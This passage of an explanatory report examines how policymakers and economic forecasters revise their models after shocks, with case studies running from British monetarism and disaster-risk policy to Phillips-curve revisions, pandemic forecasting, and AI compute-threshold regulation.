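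The cases don't show that shocks produce major changes and learning produces minor ones, though the notes also report support for this idea. External events accompanied 18 of the 28 changes classed as major (64%), compared with 60% of all changes. Learning accompanied 12 of the 20 classed as minor (60%), compared with 56% of all changes. With so few cases, differences of four or five percentage points are no evidence for the idea.

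A forecaster also can't use the counts to estimate how often a shock leads to change, because these articles mostly started from changes. Researchers would have to start from shocks and include those that no change followed. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues make a related complaint in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most such studies describe a single case and confirm one or more of the framework's pathways.

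The term "external event" is also broad. In Sabatier and Weible's diagram, it covers changes in economic conditions, public opinion, the governing coalition and the policies of neighbouring fields. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) advise researchers to follow a policy for ten years or more. If each of the four kinds of event had a 10% chance of occurring in any year, independently of the others, there would be only a 1.5% chance of a decade without any of them. A researcher who looks back ten years from a policy change will almost always find a shock before it.

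### Budgets that hardly move and then jump

Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced to political science in the early 1990s, explains how policy can change sharply without a large shock. Politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they leave most policies to specialists, who make small adjustments. Errors accumulate until a problem attracts wide attention and the government overcorrects or catches up all at once. If the need for flood defences grows by one unit a year and the government acts only when the shortfall reaches ten, spending stays flat for nine years and then jumps by ten units.

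Budgets are a convenient test because governments report them every year for many programmes. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared yearly budget changes in several Western democracies. The changes followed a power function, in which large changes become rarer much more slowly than in a normal distribution, where moderate changes are common and very large ones practically never occur. If the exponent is 2, for instance, a change twice as large as another is a quarter as common, whatever the size of the first. The pattern held in different political systems, though its strength varied with their formal institutions.

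Researchers often summarise such patterns by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose 98% of a government's budget lines move by 2% up or down each year and the rest move by 30%, with rises and cuts equally common. The standard deviation is 4.7% and the kurtosis is about 34. In a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, more than a quarter of the changes would be between 5% and 15% in either direction, and a change of 30% would occur less than once in a billion. A forecaster who predicts next year's spending from this year's would be close on 98 of every 100 lines but far off on the other two.

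High kurtosis does not prove that attention works as the theory claims, because combining steady and volatile programmes also produces it. If half the programmes have normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 1% and the other half have a standard deviation of 5%, the combined kurtosis is 5.6, although no programme alternates between calm and upheaval. Large disasters and wars could also cause large changes directly. Researchers usually measure the pattern with L-kurtosis, a variant that is less distorted by a few extreme values, but Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a recent debate over whether it is the best measure.

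The budget studies show that large changes are much more common than a forecaster would infer from the typical year. But forecasters can't use them to predict when a large change will come or whether officials will have changed their model when it does. A programme's budget can double without any change of model, for example because a minister has finally acted on 20-year-old advice.

### Do disasters change policy?

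Disasters are a better test of whether shocks change policy, because researchers can start with the events and count what followed. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls them potential "focusing events", meaning sudden, harmful events that the public and officials learn of at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better policy, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock over oil pollution, and Congress passed a new law the next year. Birkland's cases suggest that an event has more effect on policy when people already have a proposal ready.

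Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested the general claim on 85 countries. Under an international agreement, the Hyogo Framework for Action, governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. The researchers subtracted each country's average rating for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015 and compared this change with the number of disasters the country suffered in 2007–2011, and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected.

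What counts as a severe disaster in one country may be normal in another, so the researchers divided each measure by the country's own long-term average, using a database of 10,976 events since 1970. A value above 1 means the period was worse than usual for that country. This comes close to measuring surprise, since a forecaster who relied on the country's history would have expected about 1.

Most countries (63) reported progress, but those that had had unusually severe or frequent disasters did not report more progress than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. The result held for different types of hazard, for rich and poor countries, and for baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. Canada's disaster deaths were 0.41 times its 30-year average and Australia's were 2.94 times its own, yet neither country's rating changed by more than 0.05.

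Similar shocks also had different results. Chile's economic losses were 5.5 times its average, and its rating rose by 0.85, the second largest rise of all. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its average, mostly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but its rating did not change. According to Nohrstedt, in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), one reason for such differences is the political crisis that can follow an emergency, when people question the decision makers and the country's preparations.

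A government's rating of itself is a weak measure of learning. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked two countries' ratings and argue that governments had little reason to inflate them, since no money depended on the scores. But an official who rated flood warnings at 4 before a disastrous flood may realise afterwards that they deserved a 2. If the government then improves them to a 4, the rating shows no progress, although the policy is better and the official's model of the risk is more accurate. The ratings can also miss reforms that fall outside the 22 measures. Japan abolished its nuclear safety agency after the Fukushima accident and created a more independent regulator in 2012.

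A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), found that in countries with more capacity to adapt, larger economic losses led cities to do more about the type of disaster they had just experienced and about disasters in general. When disasters became more frequent, cities did less about other types of hazard. A city that neglects its heatwave plans after two floods is like a forecaster who adds a variable for the latest surprise and drops an older one. This is sensible if the floods reflect a lasting change in the climate, but dangerous if they happened by chance.

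### Paradigms that survive their failures

Hall's account of 1979 suggests that anomalies accumulate until a paradigm collapses, but historians of British policy have questioned whether this is typical. In *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, Pemberton and Oliver argue that a paradigm can fail without another replacing it wholesale, and that arguments among administrators can matter as much as elections. *Policy networks and policy learning* compares Hall's case with the "Keynesian-plus" policy of the early 1960s. Worried by slow growth, the government kept its Keynesian management of demand and added economic planning and measures to raise productivity. Keynesian policy survived that disappointment by absorbing new elements, about 15 years before Thatcher took office.

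Monetarism changed in a similar way. The Thatcher government announced strict targets for the money supply in 1980, repeatedly missed them and had almost abandoned them by 1985. Hall counts this as a second-order change because low inflation remained the main goal. But fixed targets for money growth had been central to the monetarist programme, and the paradigm continued to shape policy without them. *Of Paradigms and Power* places the governments from John Major to David Cameron within the same neoliberal paradigm and describes further gradual change over that period. Tony Blair and Gordon Brown used a larger state to improve health and education, and Cameron and George Osborne then tried to shrink it.

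Policies often change by addition. Weible, in *Policy Dynamics*, draws on a distinction between new policies that add a layer to existing ones and new policies that displace them. Colorado adopted 55 policies on oil and gas between 2007 and 2019, some of which added requirements while others removed or modified them. Such changes may eventually add up to a new structure that nobody chose as a whole. A researcher who looks only for a sudden break would then miss it, and one who compares the first year with the last may wrongly conclude that the change was sudden.

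In 2014, Matt Wilder and Michael Howlett questioned the idea of an anomaly itself. Officials have to decide whether an awkward result counts against their paradigm, and they may patch the paradigm with ideas from a rival one that is supposed to be incompatible with it. This makes Hall's theory hard to test, because its defenders can say that the anomalies were serious enough whenever a paradigm falls and not serious enough whenever it survives.

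Blyth (2013), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, finds two incompatible explanations in Hall's framework. In the one he calls Bayesian, policymakers observe failures and lower their confidence in the old ideas. In the other, people with authority decide what counts as a failure and who is to blame. These explanations predict different outcomes when a severe failure discredits ideas whose supporters remain in charge, as in the financial crisis of 2008. Mainstream policymakers had treated financial markets as largely self-correcting. After the markets collapsed, governments briefly spent heavily to support demand, but by 2010 many had turned to cutting deficits.

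Blyth's emphasis on authority seems to explain the turn to austerity better than Bayesian updating does. Policymakers could have kept their model because they blamed poor bank regulation and thought the rest of the model was sound, which would amount to adding a variable. By the earlier formula for dividing blame, that would be reasonable if they had much less confidence in the regulation than in the model before 2008, but few had expressed any doubt about regulation then. Authority also explains why the blame moved so quickly from banks to government borrowing, even though much of that borrowing resulted from the banking crisis. Some officials may still have sincerely updated in the way the formula describes.

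### Whose model changed?

A policy may stay the same because analysts did not change their minds, or because they did but could not change the policy. Hall's British cases include every combination of changed or unchanged views with changed or unchanged policy.

| | Policy kept its course | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts kept their model | Most annual budgets, which altered only the settings | 1979: ministers adopted monetarism while most government economists remained Keynesian |
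| Analysts revised their view | Early 1980s: officials had concluded that strict money targets were unworkable, but the prime minister resisted | 1971: the Bank decided that the demand for money was stable and replaced its lending limits |

The case of 1979 makes it harder to use policy changes as a measure of learning. The government's forecasting no longer matched its policy, because the people who understood the old model best had not abandoned it. They may have been stubborn, or they may have judged correctly that the new model had its own faults, as the failure of the money targets suggests. Economists later revised their models, more because of research than because of elections.

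In the early 1980s the prime minister caused the delay. A forecaster who assumed that the government's official targets reflected the Treasury's real opinion would have expected strict control of the money supply to continue. Talking to the officials who ran the policy would have been a better guide. The Advocacy Coalition Framework implies the same caution. It predicts that the core of a policy will survive as long as the coalition that introduced it stays in power, unless a higher authority intervenes. This can hold even if many experts outside the coalition have changed their minds.

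For the same reason, Nohrstedt's finding that little extra policy change follows disasters does not show that disaster experts fail to learn. Engineers may revise their estimate of the highest likely flood within weeks, then wait ten years for the money to raise a flood wall.

### AI rules based on training computation

Lawmakers faced a similar choice in 2025 and 2026 about how to revise the criteria for which AI models need special rules. Several laws use training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

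Lawmakers set these thresholds on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable, and so more dangerous. This was a good approximation when developers improved models mainly by making them larger, but it became less accurate as they found more efficient algorithms, trained small models on the outputs of large ones and let models compute for longer before answering. A model below the threshold can now have abilities that lawmakers expected only above it.

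Moving the computation threshold would be a re-estimation. Keeping it and adding criteria such as test results or the number of users would add variables. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a restructuring in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their rules would apply to developers with certain characteristics, such as high spending on AI research, and would cover a developer's conduct as a whole. They argue that a rule tied to one finished model can miss risks that come from how a company protects its models or uses them internally.

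Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for keeping training computation as a first filter and then examining the models it selects more closely. Regulators can measure computation cheaply and estimate it before training begins, while most of a model's dangerous abilities show up only when someone tests the finished model. Spending is also only a proxy for danger, and a small company that builds on someone else's model could escape a rule based on spending.

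How lawmakers combine criteria matters as much as which ones they choose. Suppose a large company trains a capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a small company trains another with 2 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ covers only the second model, and a rule for large developers covers only the first. A law that applies when either condition is met covers both models, while a law that requires both conditions covers neither. The EU's approach is close to requiring either condition, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including its number of users. California requires both for its strictest duties, which apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

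If the next surprise is a small but dangerous model from a leading company, a rule based on the developer will handle it better than any adjustment of the threshold. If it comes from a company nobody was watching, both approaches will fail, and only tests of what models can do would help. Lawmakers don't know which to expect. That favours adding criteria for now and covering any model that meets at least one, even though this will include some harmless models.

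Authority over these revisions is divided much as Hall would expect. The Commission can change the EU's threshold and add indicators by itself, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law to base it on developers. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027. It can recommend a different basis for the rules, and the legislature decides whether to adopt it.

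## How have economists revised their models after forecast failures?

Economists who forecast inflation often publish their equations, so anyone can see which terms they changed after a failure. Much of this record concerns the Phillips curve, in which inflation falls as unemployment rises. Forecasts based on it were wrong in the 1970s, when both rose; after 2008, when inflation fell less than high unemployment implied; and in 2021–2023, when inflation rose much more than forecasters expected. Each time, some economists added a term to the curve or to the model around it, while others argued that the structure was wrong.

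### Supply shocks in the 1970s

A simple version of the curve is

π(t) = a + b × π(t−1) − c × u(t) + error,

where π is inflation and u is unemployment. Past inflation appears because wages and prices adjust slowly, and because people use it to guess what inflation will be. After the oil price rise of October 1973, inflation and unemployment rose together for several years. The equation could match this only with a run of large positive errors.

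Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, added a term for supply shocks such as a jump in oil or food prices:

π(t) = a + b × π(t−1) − c × u(t) + d × z(t) + error,

where z measures the shock. He called this the "triangle" model because inflation depends on inertia, demand and supply. The version in *The Phillips Curve Now and Then* measures demand by the level and growth of output relative to its trend, instead of unemployment. The supply term also explains why unemployment rose. If total spending grows by 8% a year and prices by 5%, output grows by about 3%. If dearer oil raises inflation to 9% while spending still grows by 8%, output shrinks by about 1% and firms lay off workers.

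Other economists in the Keynesian tradition made similar changes. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes how Lawrence Klein ran simulations on the Wharton model, a large American forecasting model. A change in taxes or spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a rise in food or fuel prices raised both. Klein thought that forecasters had neglected energy because it made up a small share of national income. Otto Eckstein used another large model to simulate separate shocks from energy, farm prices, monetary policy, the exchange rate, price controls and the government's budget. Only the energy shock reproduced high inflation and high unemployment together.

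These revisions added a variable without changing the old relation. They were easy to check, since oil prices are public and the date of the shock was known. But Eckstein's simulations could not rule out policy as a cause, because they relied on the assumption that people would behave the same way after policy changed. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent disputed that assumption.

### The Lucas critique

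In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1979), Lucas and Sargent described the 1970s as "econometric failure on a grand scale". Models of the late 1960s had predicted that the United States could keep unemployment at 4% by accepting 4% inflation. According to these models, the inflationary policies of the 1970s should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s. Instead, unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s.

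Lucas had set out the underlying argument, now called the Lucas critique, in a paper published in 1976. The equations of a forecasting model describe how people behave, and people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. A change of policy will therefore change the equations, so a model fitted under the old policy can't predict the effects of a new one. In the notation above, the alternative to the Keynesian equation is

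π(t) = expected π(t) − c × (u(t) − u*) + error,

where u* is the unemployment rate when inflation is as expected. Expected inflation is the best forecast people can make from what they know, including how the government usually behaves.

Suppose u* is 5% and c is 0.5. The government aims for 2% inflation but lets half of any deviation persist into the next year, so people expect inflation of 1 + 0.5 × π(t−1). An economist who fits the simple curve to data from this period finds

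π(t) = 3.5 + 0.5 × π(t−1) − 0.5 × u(t).

The equation fits and forecasts well. It also implies that the government could hold unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 4%. But when the government tries this, people come to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5%. The coefficient of 0.5 on past inflation reflected the old policy and disappears when the policy changes.

The economist now sees inflation of 4% each year, but the equation gives 3%. An intercept correction of one point removes the forecast error, but the corrected equation implies that unemployment would fall to 3% if inflation rose to 6%, which is wrong for the same reason as before. Lucas and Sargent pointed out that model builders routinely used such corrections, known as "add-factors", to offset their models' drift from the data. They accepted that the models could make very short-term forecasts, provided nobody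 used them to choose between policies.

Lucas and Sargent also thought it futile to change a few equations or add a few variables. Infinitely many sets of causal relations can produce the same movements in the data. Model builders chose among these sets mainly by excluding certain variables from certain equations, for example by assuming that consumption depended only on income. Lucas and Sargent objected that few of these exclusions were justified, because people acting in their own interests would use almost any variable that helped them predict prices or taxes. Adding variables makes it even harder to choose among the sets, because each added variable removes an exclusion that the model needed.

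Lucas and Sargent proposed building models on the assumptions that markets clear and that people make the best use of limited information. In such a model, a firm that sees its own price rise may mistake general inflation for higher demand for its product and produce more. Output therefore rises with unexpected inflation, but a government can't exploit this for long because it can't keep surprising people in the same direction. They admitted that nobody had yet built a successful model of this kind that was as detailed as the Keynesian ones.

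### Did people's behaviour change?

The two sides made different predictions about b, the coefficient on past inflation. It should have changed when policy did if the critique explained the forecast errors, but it could have stayed the same if supply shocks explained them. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe how younger Keynesians tested these predictions.

Using data from 1955 to 1987, Alan Blinder estimated how inflation depended on its own past and found no statistically significant change in the coefficients. Olivier Blanchard started with a Phillips curve estimated in 1978, before Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve and sharply tightened monetary policy. He re-estimated it, adding one year of data at a time, and found little effect of the new policy, at least until 1982. Gordon and Stephen King found a break in the growth of the money supply in 1967, but none in their equation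 for inflation.

The stable coefficients are fairly good evidence that changed behaviour did not cause the large errors in inflation forecasts, but weaker evidence against the Lucas critique in general. Blanchard noted that they might mean people had not changed how they formed expectations, or that expectations mattered little for wages. He also found that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates had shifted, as Lucas would have predicted. Bennett McCallum objected that people may not have believed the Federal Reserve would keep its policy tight, in which case they had no reason to behave differently.

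In a 1982 letter to the economist Stanley Fischer, Lucas separated the question of whether unstable parameters were a serious fault in models used to judge policies from the question of whether they had caused the forecast errors of the 1970s. The evidence roughly suggests that he was right about the first and wrong about the second. Forecasters could correct much of the error by adding supply shocks to their models, but governments still had reason to distrust the old equations when predicting the effects of a new policy.

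Economists revised their models before tests had settled the matter. Blinder complained that no data from the 1970s had refuted Keynes's theory as Mercury's orbit had refuted Newton's, and that economists had chosen an elegant theory over evidence. In *The History of the Phillips Curve*, Gordon (2008) describes a field that split into two branches after 1975. One combined supply shocks with inertia, and the other relied on expectations that can jump when people anticipate a change of policy. Gordon thinks the first explains postwar American inflation better, but the second had more influence on the models that many central banks were using by 2008.

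### Financial frictions after 2008

Those models are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In them, households and firms plan ahead, and random shocks disturb the economy. Lenders played little part in most versions, so the models could not explain well how a banking crisis could cause a deep recession.

Economists responded by adding financial frictions, obstacles that make borrowing more expensive for firms with little wealth of their own. Take a firm with assets worth 100 and debts of 80. If its assets lose a tenth of their value, its own wealth falls by half, from 20 to 10. Lenders then charge it more, it invests less, and asset prices fall further. The model gains a new variable, the gap between interest rates on risky and safe loans, and a new feedback that changes how investment responds to every other shock. Because the old relations change, this counts as restructuring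 part of the model, though the assumptions about how people plan and form expectations stay the same.

Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide tested such a model in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015). All the model's main components existed before the crisis. They estimated it on data up to the third quarter of 2008, then added the rise in financial stress in the fourth quarter. It predicted a sharp contraction in output and a long but modest fall in inflation, which is close to what happened.

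The test shows that a better structure already existed in 2008 and that forecasters could have used it, but not that they could have foreseen the crisis, since the model needed information about the financial stress. The three economists also knew how the recession had turned out when they chose which earlier model to test.

Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2018) that the DSGE framework itself was at fault. In his view, it rested on a poor account of how people behave, and models with a single representative household could not show how the distribution of wealth and debt contributes to a crisis. Adding financial frictions would then change the theory's auxiliary assumptions but leave its mistaken core in place. Lucas and Sargent had remarked in 1979 that Keynesians could hope to find a better model based on roughly the same ideas, because a theoretical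 framework is always broader than any particular set of equations. The remark also applies to Lucas and Sargent's own successors. The success of the 2015 test counts against Stiglitz's claim as it applies to forecasting output and inflation after a crisis has begun, but has less bearing on his complaint about what causes crises.

Gordon also had to revisit his model after 2008, when inflation fell less than high unemployment implied. Many economists concluded that the Phillips curve had become flatter, meaning that c had fallen. In *The Phillips Curve is Alive and Well*, Gordon (2013) kept the slope and changed how he measured unemployment. He gave more weight to people who had been out of work for 26 weeks or less, because he thought they hold down inflation more than the long-term unemployed do. He estimated that the total unemployment rate compatible with steady inflation had risen from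 4.8% in 2007 to 6.5%.

Five years later, in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve Viewed from a Half Century's Perspective*, Gordon (2018) wrote that the slope had flattened in the past decade after all. Inflation had responded weakly to high unemployment in 2009–2013 and again to low unemployment in 2016–2018. The first period overlaps with the one his earlier revision had explained without any flattening. The years of low unemployment provided a second test, like the year 6 reading in the trend example.

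### The pandemic: larger shocks or different ones

Covid-19 forced forecasters to choose a revision with almost no data. American output fell by 9% in the second quarter of 2020, while its largest quarterly fall in the recession after 2008 had been 2%. Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, compares the main choices using a standard forecasting equation,

X(t) = B × X(t−1) + C × shock(t),

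where X is a list of economic variables, C determines how hard a shock hits them and B determines how long its effects last.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri treated the pandemic as a run of ordinary shocks that were unusually large. They multiplied the shock term by a factor s, which was large in those months and then faded back to 1. The estimation weights each month by 1/s², so a month with shocks ten times the normal size counts for only a hundredth as much as a normal month and is treated mostly as noise. A model fitted to the pandemic data without this change could predict a recession that deepened forever. The change kept B almost the same and made the forecast ranges much wider.

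Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti instead added a Covid shock, which was zero before March 2020 and accounted for everything unexpected in March and April. They assumed that its effects would spread through the economy in the same way as those of past shocks. As a result, they forecast much too slow a recovery. Unemployment fell and consumption rose so fast that both moved outside even the model's 95% probability range.

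Ho traces the error to the unchanged B. Many of the layoffs were temporary, so unemployment was likely to fall sooner than after an ordinary recession. If a shock raises unemployment by 10 percentage points and 90% of the effect survives each quarter, 6.6 points remain after a year, but if half survives, only 0.6 remain. Forecasters knew about the temporary layoffs at the time but had no data to estimate a new B.

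His advice is to assume that B is probably close to its old value, without fixing it there. The forecast ranges would then have been wide enough to include a quick recovery, and each new month of data could have updated the model. Adding other kinds of data posed a similar problem. Case numbers and measures of people's movements were plainly relevant, but forecasters who included them had to guess how these measures were related to output and jobs.

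### Shortages or a bent curve?

Inflation rose far above most forecasts, reaching about 9% in the United States in June 2022. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard kept a conventional model of wages and prices. They measured labour market tightness by vacancies per unemployed worker, and included energy prices, food prices and internet searches for the word "shortage" as a measure of shortages. They found that price shocks and shortages caused most of the early rise in inflation. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its effect grew and was likely to last longer.

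Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson changed the shape of the Phillips curve in *It's Baaack* (2023). In their model, inflation responds weakly to the labour market while there are fewer vacancies than unemployed workers. Once vacancies outnumber the unemployed, firms bid against one another for workers and the curve becomes steep. They attributed the surge in inflation in the 2020s mainly to this labour shortage.

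Like the bent trend, this changes the model's structure even if a forecaster writes it as an extra variable. It has an advantage over a dummy variable that begins on a chosen date, because vacancies and unemployment are measured every month and a forecaster can tell beforehand when the steep part will apply.

Suppose the ratio of vacancies to unemployment rises from 1 to 2 and inflation rises from 2% to 7%. In the first model, the tighter labour market adds one percentage point and shortages add four, while in the second, the tighter labour market adds all five because the curve is steep in that range.

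| What happens next | Shortages added | Curve bent |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio falls to 1.2, shortages continue | 6.2% | 3% |
| Shortages end, the ratio stays at 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Both ease | 2.2% | 3% |

Shortages of labour and goods both eased in the United States in 2023. Inflation fell a long way while unemployment stayed low, which supporters of either model could claim as a success. Benigno and Eggertsson had argued that a steep Phillips curve would allow inflation to fall without a serious recession, while the other model implied that inflation would drop as goods shortages disappeared. Economists would need a period with scarce labour and plentiful goods, or the reverse, to tell the models apart. Until then, a forecaster would do better to keep both than to choose the one that fits 2022 more closely.

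### The Bank of England after the surge

The Bank of England had also underestimated inflation, and it asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the Bank's forecasts, like those of other central banks, had become less accurate during the surge. He was more critical of the Bank's methods. Some software was out of date, and the main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had serious shortcomings. Staff compensated with other models, improvised fixes and a lot of judgement, which made the system hard to use for analysing alternatives.

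Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank modernise its software, replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS, and publish scenarios showing what would happen if important assumptions proved wrong. He also wanted staff to trace large forecast errors to their sources, and to discuss with the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, whether those errors came from a change in the economy's structure, faulty models or faulty judgements. Forecasters would then have to choose deliberately between kinds of revision that they might otherwise make by habit.

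By the start of 2026 the Bank had published scenarios alongside its main forecast and begun to publish technical papers on its models. The committee's minutes by then included a statement by each member explaining their vote. These changes make it easier to see what the forecast depends on. They mostly affect how the Bank uses and explains its models, and are little evidence of whether the equations have improved.

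Forecasters outside central banks also rely heavily on judgement. The European Central Bank sent participants in its Survey of Professional Forecasters special questionnaires about their methods in 2008, 2013 and 2018. Respondents commonly reported combining models with judgement, so their published forecasts can change even if their equations stay the same.

A large revision after a surprise such as an earthquake may be partly a response to months of earlier news. In *Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks* (2020), Scott Baker, Tucker McElroy and Xuguang Sheng matched individual economic forecasts to natural disasters in 54 countries. After a disaster, forecasters who normally updated rarely tended to update at once and move towards the previous consensus, while those who updated often tended to move away from it. The researchers think a disaster makes inattentive forecasters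 catch up on information they had missed, while attentive ones, who already had that information, become less certain what will happen.

### Splitting a forecast revision into its causes

Two economists at the Bank of England developed a way of tracing errors to their sources. Brignone and Piffer (2026), in *Structural forecast analysis*, start from a model of the same kind as Ho's. In the simplest case, the parameters are known, nobody revises the old data, and the forecaster assumes that future shocks will be zero. The forecast for a later period then changes only because of the latest shock, by

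revision h periods later = Bʰ × C × latest shock.

With one variable and B equal to 0.5, an error of two points raises the next three forecasts by 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

With several variables, a forecast can be exactly right and still need revision. Brignone and Piffer simulate an economy in which demand and supply shocks hit at once. Higher demand raises both output growth and inflation, while better supply raises output growth and lowers inflation.

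| | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Demand shock | +1 | +1 |
| Supply shock | +1 | −1 |
| Forecast error | +2 | 0 |

The inflation forecast has no error only because a demand shock and a supply shock have cancelled out. The effect of the demand shock fades from the start, while the effect of the supply shock grows for two periods. After two periods, demand adds about 0.7 points to inflation and supply subtracts 1.2, so the forecast should fall by about half a point. A forecaster who revises only after seeing an error would leave it unchanged.

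Forecasters re-estimate their parameters as data arrive, and statistical offices revise old figures. Brignone and Piffer therefore divide each forecast error or forecast revision into the effects of new shocks, changes in the interpretation of past shocks, and changes in the model's fixed terms, mainly the long-run average to which forecasts return. If a forecast assumes a future path, such as one for interest rates, they count any change in that path separately.

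They applied this to a small model of the British economy with four variables: the Bank's interest rate, output, consumer prices and oil prices. For each quarter from late 2021 to mid-2025, they used only the data available at the time. In the second quarter of 2022, prices rose by about 2.25 percentage points more than the model had predicted a quarter earlier. Supply and energy shocks explained only about one point of this. In the model, much of the rest came from strong demand and loose monetary policy.

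In the next quarter, inflation was below the forecast. New shocks explained part of the miss, but a large part came from lower estimates of how inflationary earlier shocks had been. In the last quarter of 2022, the inflation forecast rose again, mostly because of demand and partly because the estimated long-run average had risen.

| Average share of the forecast error | Inflation | Output growth |
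|---|---|---|
| New shocks | 71% | 60% |
| Past shocks reinterpreted | 21% | 31% |
| Fixed terms changed | 8% | 9% |

On average, more than a quarter of the inflation error and two-fifths of the output error came from changes in the model's interpretation of past events. If other models behave like this one, a forecaster who attributes a whole error to the latest events will often be wrong. Brignone and Piffer present their model as an illustration and do not claim that it identifies the true causes of British inflation. The model separates demand shocks from supply shocks by assuming the direction in which each moves output and prices.

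The method also keeps the model's structure fixed. One part of the error comes from new shocks, which require no revision of the model, and the other two come from re-estimation, so no part is attributed to the model's structure. If Benigno and Eggertsson are right that the Phillips curve bends, a model with straight-line relations could treat the extra inflation as an unusually large demand shock. The Bank's economists would then explain the whole error without mentioning the bend.

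## Which kind of revision makes the next forecast more accurate?

A forecaster can correctly identify what caused a surprise and still make worse forecasts after adding it to the model. The forecaster has to estimate how strongly the cause affects the outcome, often from a few observations, and a bad estimate can make forecasts less accurate than leaving the cause out.

### When to leave out a real cause

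Suppose a quantity y depends on a factor x:

y = b × x + noise,

where x averages zero and the forecaster knows its next value. Leaving x out makes each forecast wrong by b × x, which adds b² times the variance of x to the average squared error. Including x means using an estimate of b. The variance of that estimate is about the noise variance divided by the number of observations and by the variance of x. The forecast multiplies the estimate by x, so the variance of x cancels and the added error is about the noise variance divided by the number of observations.

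With 25 observations and variances of 1, the costs are:

| True b | Cost of leaving x out | Cost of estimating b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If b is 0.1, x affects y, but the forecaster will do better without it until there are about 100 observations. If b is 0.5, the forecaster should include x. Including x and leaving it out give equally accurate forecasts on average when b is as large as the standard error of its estimate, here 0.2.

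Including ten mutually unrelated factors, each with a coefficient of 0.1, would remove 0.1 from the expected squared error but add 0.4, so a forecaster who adds a true cause after every surprise can end up with a worse model. The forecaster also sees only the estimate of b, which will usually overstate a factor's effect if the factor was chosen because it fits a large error.

Knowing the coefficient b on an added variable x helps little if nobody can forecast x. Gordon's supply-shock term explained much of the inflation of the 1970s, but to benefit from it in early 1973, a forecaster would have needed to know that oil prices were about to jump. If the best guess for x is its average, adding x doesn't change the forecast.

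The arithmetic also assumes that the future resembles the 25 observations. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, collects cases where this kind of assumption failed. Oil prices helped predict share prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so. The indicators that would have helped forecast the recession of 2007–2009 differed from those that work in normal times. Some trading rules stopped working soon after researchers published them, possibly because investors used them until the pattern disappeared.

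To find such changes, Rossi recommends checking how well a model has forecast recently rather than testing whether its parameters have shifted, because a break in the parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Suppose b stays at 0.5 but the variance of x falls from 1 to 0.1. Including x used to reduce the squared error by 0.21 and now reduces it by 0.02. If b instead rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the variance stays at 1, using the old value of b adds only 0.01 to the squared error.

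### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

Clements and Hendry developed a theory of forecasting for economies that change without warning. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, explains that the most damaging changes are "location shifts", in which the average level of a quantity suddenly moves. Most economic models forecast a return to a long-run average, so after a location shift they keep forecasting a return to the old average. In the recession after 2008, a standard statistical model forecast rising American output while output was falling sharply. The Bank of England's COMPASS model made the same mistake for Britain when economists later ran it on that period.

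Suppose inflation averages 2%, half of any deviation from the average lasts into the next year, and the noise has a variance of 1. If the average moves to 5% and inflation settles there, the old model still forecasts that half of the three-point gap will close, so its forecasts average 3.5%. They stay 1.5 points too low on average, which adds 2.25 to the average squared error. If instead the average had stayed at 2% and the share of a deviation that lasts had risen from 50% to 80%, the old model would still have been right on average, and its average squared error would have risen by only 0.25.

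Two crude methods adapt much faster: an intercept correction equal to the model's last error, and a no-change forecast, which simply repeats the latest figure. Their average squared errors in this example are:

| Method | Average still 2% | Inflation settled around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the old average | 1.00 | 3.25 |
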